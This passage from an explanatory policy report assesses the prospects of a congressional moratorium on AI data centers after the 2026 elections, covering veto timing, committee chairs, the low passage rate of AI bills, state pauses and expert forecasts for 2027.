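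Sanders could ask the Senate to pass the moratorium by unanimous consent, as Jon Husted did with the ratepayer bill in September, but any one senator could block it. He could also try to attach the moratorium to a bill Congress has to pass, such as one funding the government. He would need the cooperation of leaders who have not endorsed a halt.

Even if Congress suddenly passed a moratorium, it might not have time to override a veto. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before the time is up, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress gets no chance to override him. This is called a pocket veto, and Trump could use it on any bill that reached him after about 22 December.

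Both bills expire at noon on 3 January 2027, along with any signatures on a petition. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could introduce new versions within days, because the text is already written. Their allies would all have to sign on again, so the first cosponsor counts would look small even if support had grown. It would be fairer to compare those counts with the nine cosponsors the House bill had on its first day.

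The sponsors could also change the text. Without the export ban, the House bill would probably no longer have to clear the Foreign Affairs Committee. An end date would address part of the China argument. An exemption for projects already under construction would win over some members worried about local jobs, but it would also let many data centers go ahead. Each change would bring the bill closer to the pauses that states have adopted and further from what Sanders says he wants.

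As of 6 December, neither sponsor had announced a plan to reintroduce the bill, as far as public reports show. A new version is very likely, though, because Sanders said after the elections that Democrats "must enact" a moratorium. The House bill's number may be a clue to its prospects, because the House usually reserves the lowest numbers for the Speaker's priorities.

### Who will control the committees

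Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce. He could then hold hearings on a halt and call witnesses whom Guthrie had little reason to invite, such as residents suing over a project or state regulators who turned one down. A committee vote would be riskier because Ocasio-Cortez was the only formal supporter on the committee as of 31 August. If Pallone's fellow Democrats voted the bill down, companies would have even less reason to take his talk of a moratorium seriously.

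Investigating may be the most useful thing he can do. Without passing a law, a House committee can subpoena much of the information the Sanders bill would make public. It could not cover every site every quarter, but it could get the contracts behind a dozen of the largest projects and publish them. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), expects more investigations under Democratic control and tells companies that their risks will depend partly on who leads the committees.

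Times Republican identified Jim McGovern as the top Democrat on House Rules, which puts him in line to chair it. As chair, he could let Ocasio-Cortez offer the moratorium as a floor amendment to a data center bill, without a vote in Pallone's committee. But the Speaker chooses the majority's members on Rules and expects them to follow his wishes, so McGovern is unlikely to allow a vote that Jeffries wants to avoid.

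Pingree is expected to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, which could give her a way to limit data centers on federal land. The department manages much of the federal land where developers have applied to build them, and Congress often uses spending bills to bar agencies from spending money on particular activities. A ban on processing those applications would stop federal approvals for a year at a time, and it would be in a bill the president needs to sign to keep the department open. The halt would be very partial because companies build nearly all data centers on private land, which the ban wouldn't cover. Republicans would resist this ban too, but unlike the Sanders bill, it could be part of a bargain.

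Maria Cantwell of Washington is the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) identified her as its ranking member and described her as having long focused on workforce development, which overlaps with the bill's concern about AI and jobs. That focus is a reason to expect hearings on retraining and displaced workers, but it gives little indication of her position on a halt. She had not cosponsored the bill by early November, and her state is home to Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest builders of data centers.

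Sanders will have some power of his own. As the ranking member of the Senate committee on health, education and labor, he could soon chair hearings on AI and jobs. Schumer also kept him on the leadership team as chair of outreach, even though Sanders was the only member of the team to publicly confirm voting against Schumer, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026). Warner is also on the team. Sanders can argue for a vote at leadership meetings, but Schumer decides whether to hold one.

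### How often AI bills pass

The Atlantic reported in November 2026 that one of about 150 AI-focused bills in Trump's second term had passed. That bill was presumably the Take It Down Act of 2025, the law against publishing sexual deepfakes. Unlike the Sanders bill, it had support from both parties and the White House, and it did not threaten the AI industry's growth.

One law from 150 bills is a success rate of about 0.7 percent, but an estimate based on a single success is rough. If each AI bill had a 2 percent chance of becoming law, 150 bills would still produce one law or none about a fifth of the time. The count also depends on what qualifies as an AI-focused bill. Many bills have a companion in the other chamber, and counting both makes the success rate look lower because normally at most one becomes law.

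A base rate that counts only separate bills misses rules that Congress puts inside larger ones. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs before the elections. The Senate blocked that measure, but by 3 December a firmer cost rule had become law as part of the permitting bill.

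The record also comes from a Republican-controlled Congress. Democratic chairs will take up bills that Guthrie and Cruz ignored, so more AI bills should pass the House. But the Senate threshold and the veto will remain, and the moratorium faces stronger opposition than a typical AI bill. The Sanders text seems to have a less than 1 percent chance of becoming law before January 2029.

### Forecasts for 2027

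Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute expects members to propose something similar in the new Congress but told Edwards it is "unclear how much steam it will gain." The other experts Edwards interviewed mostly expected regulation. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia listed separate electricity rates for data centers, stricter environmental monitoring and an end to nondisclosure agreements. Tim Profeta of Duke University said he would not be surprised if new Democratic leaders paused development while they studied the matter, but he expected them to look for ways to let responsible projects proceed, as the governors of Virginia and New Jersey have.

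Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, was more optimistic about big changes. Writing the day after the elections, he predicted that Congress would pass a law on the most advanced AI models in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval before release. He added that data center moratoriums "may even be on the table." He argued that Democrats need only four Republican senators, that the defeat would free Republicans to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign a bill he would once have rejected.

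That reasoning is more convincing for safety testing than for a halt. AI companies have asked for some oversight of their models, and Republicans have worked on the subject. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim expects Congress to go beyond. On 1 December, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Democrats should deliver rules for AI before 2028. A law of the kind Hashim describes would largely meet the first of the Sanders bill's eight conditions while construction continued. Some members who support a halt mainly because of AI's dangers might then lose interest.

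States may also stop a good deal of construction before Congress does. The morning after the elections, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity, Hashim reported. Texas has since lifted its pause, though its new governor has promised another. Widespread state action would reduce the pressure on Congress, because the members hearing the most complaints would represent places where building had already stopped. It could also lead companies to ask for one federal standard instead of many state rules, which would give Democrats something to bargain with.

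A national halt would have a more realistic chance of passing after the 2028 elections. Mesa expects the fight over the filibuster to wait until then, when Democrats could hold the White House and have a reason to change the rule. Any bill introduced in 2027 will have expired by then, so the sponsors would need to introduce the moratorium a third time.
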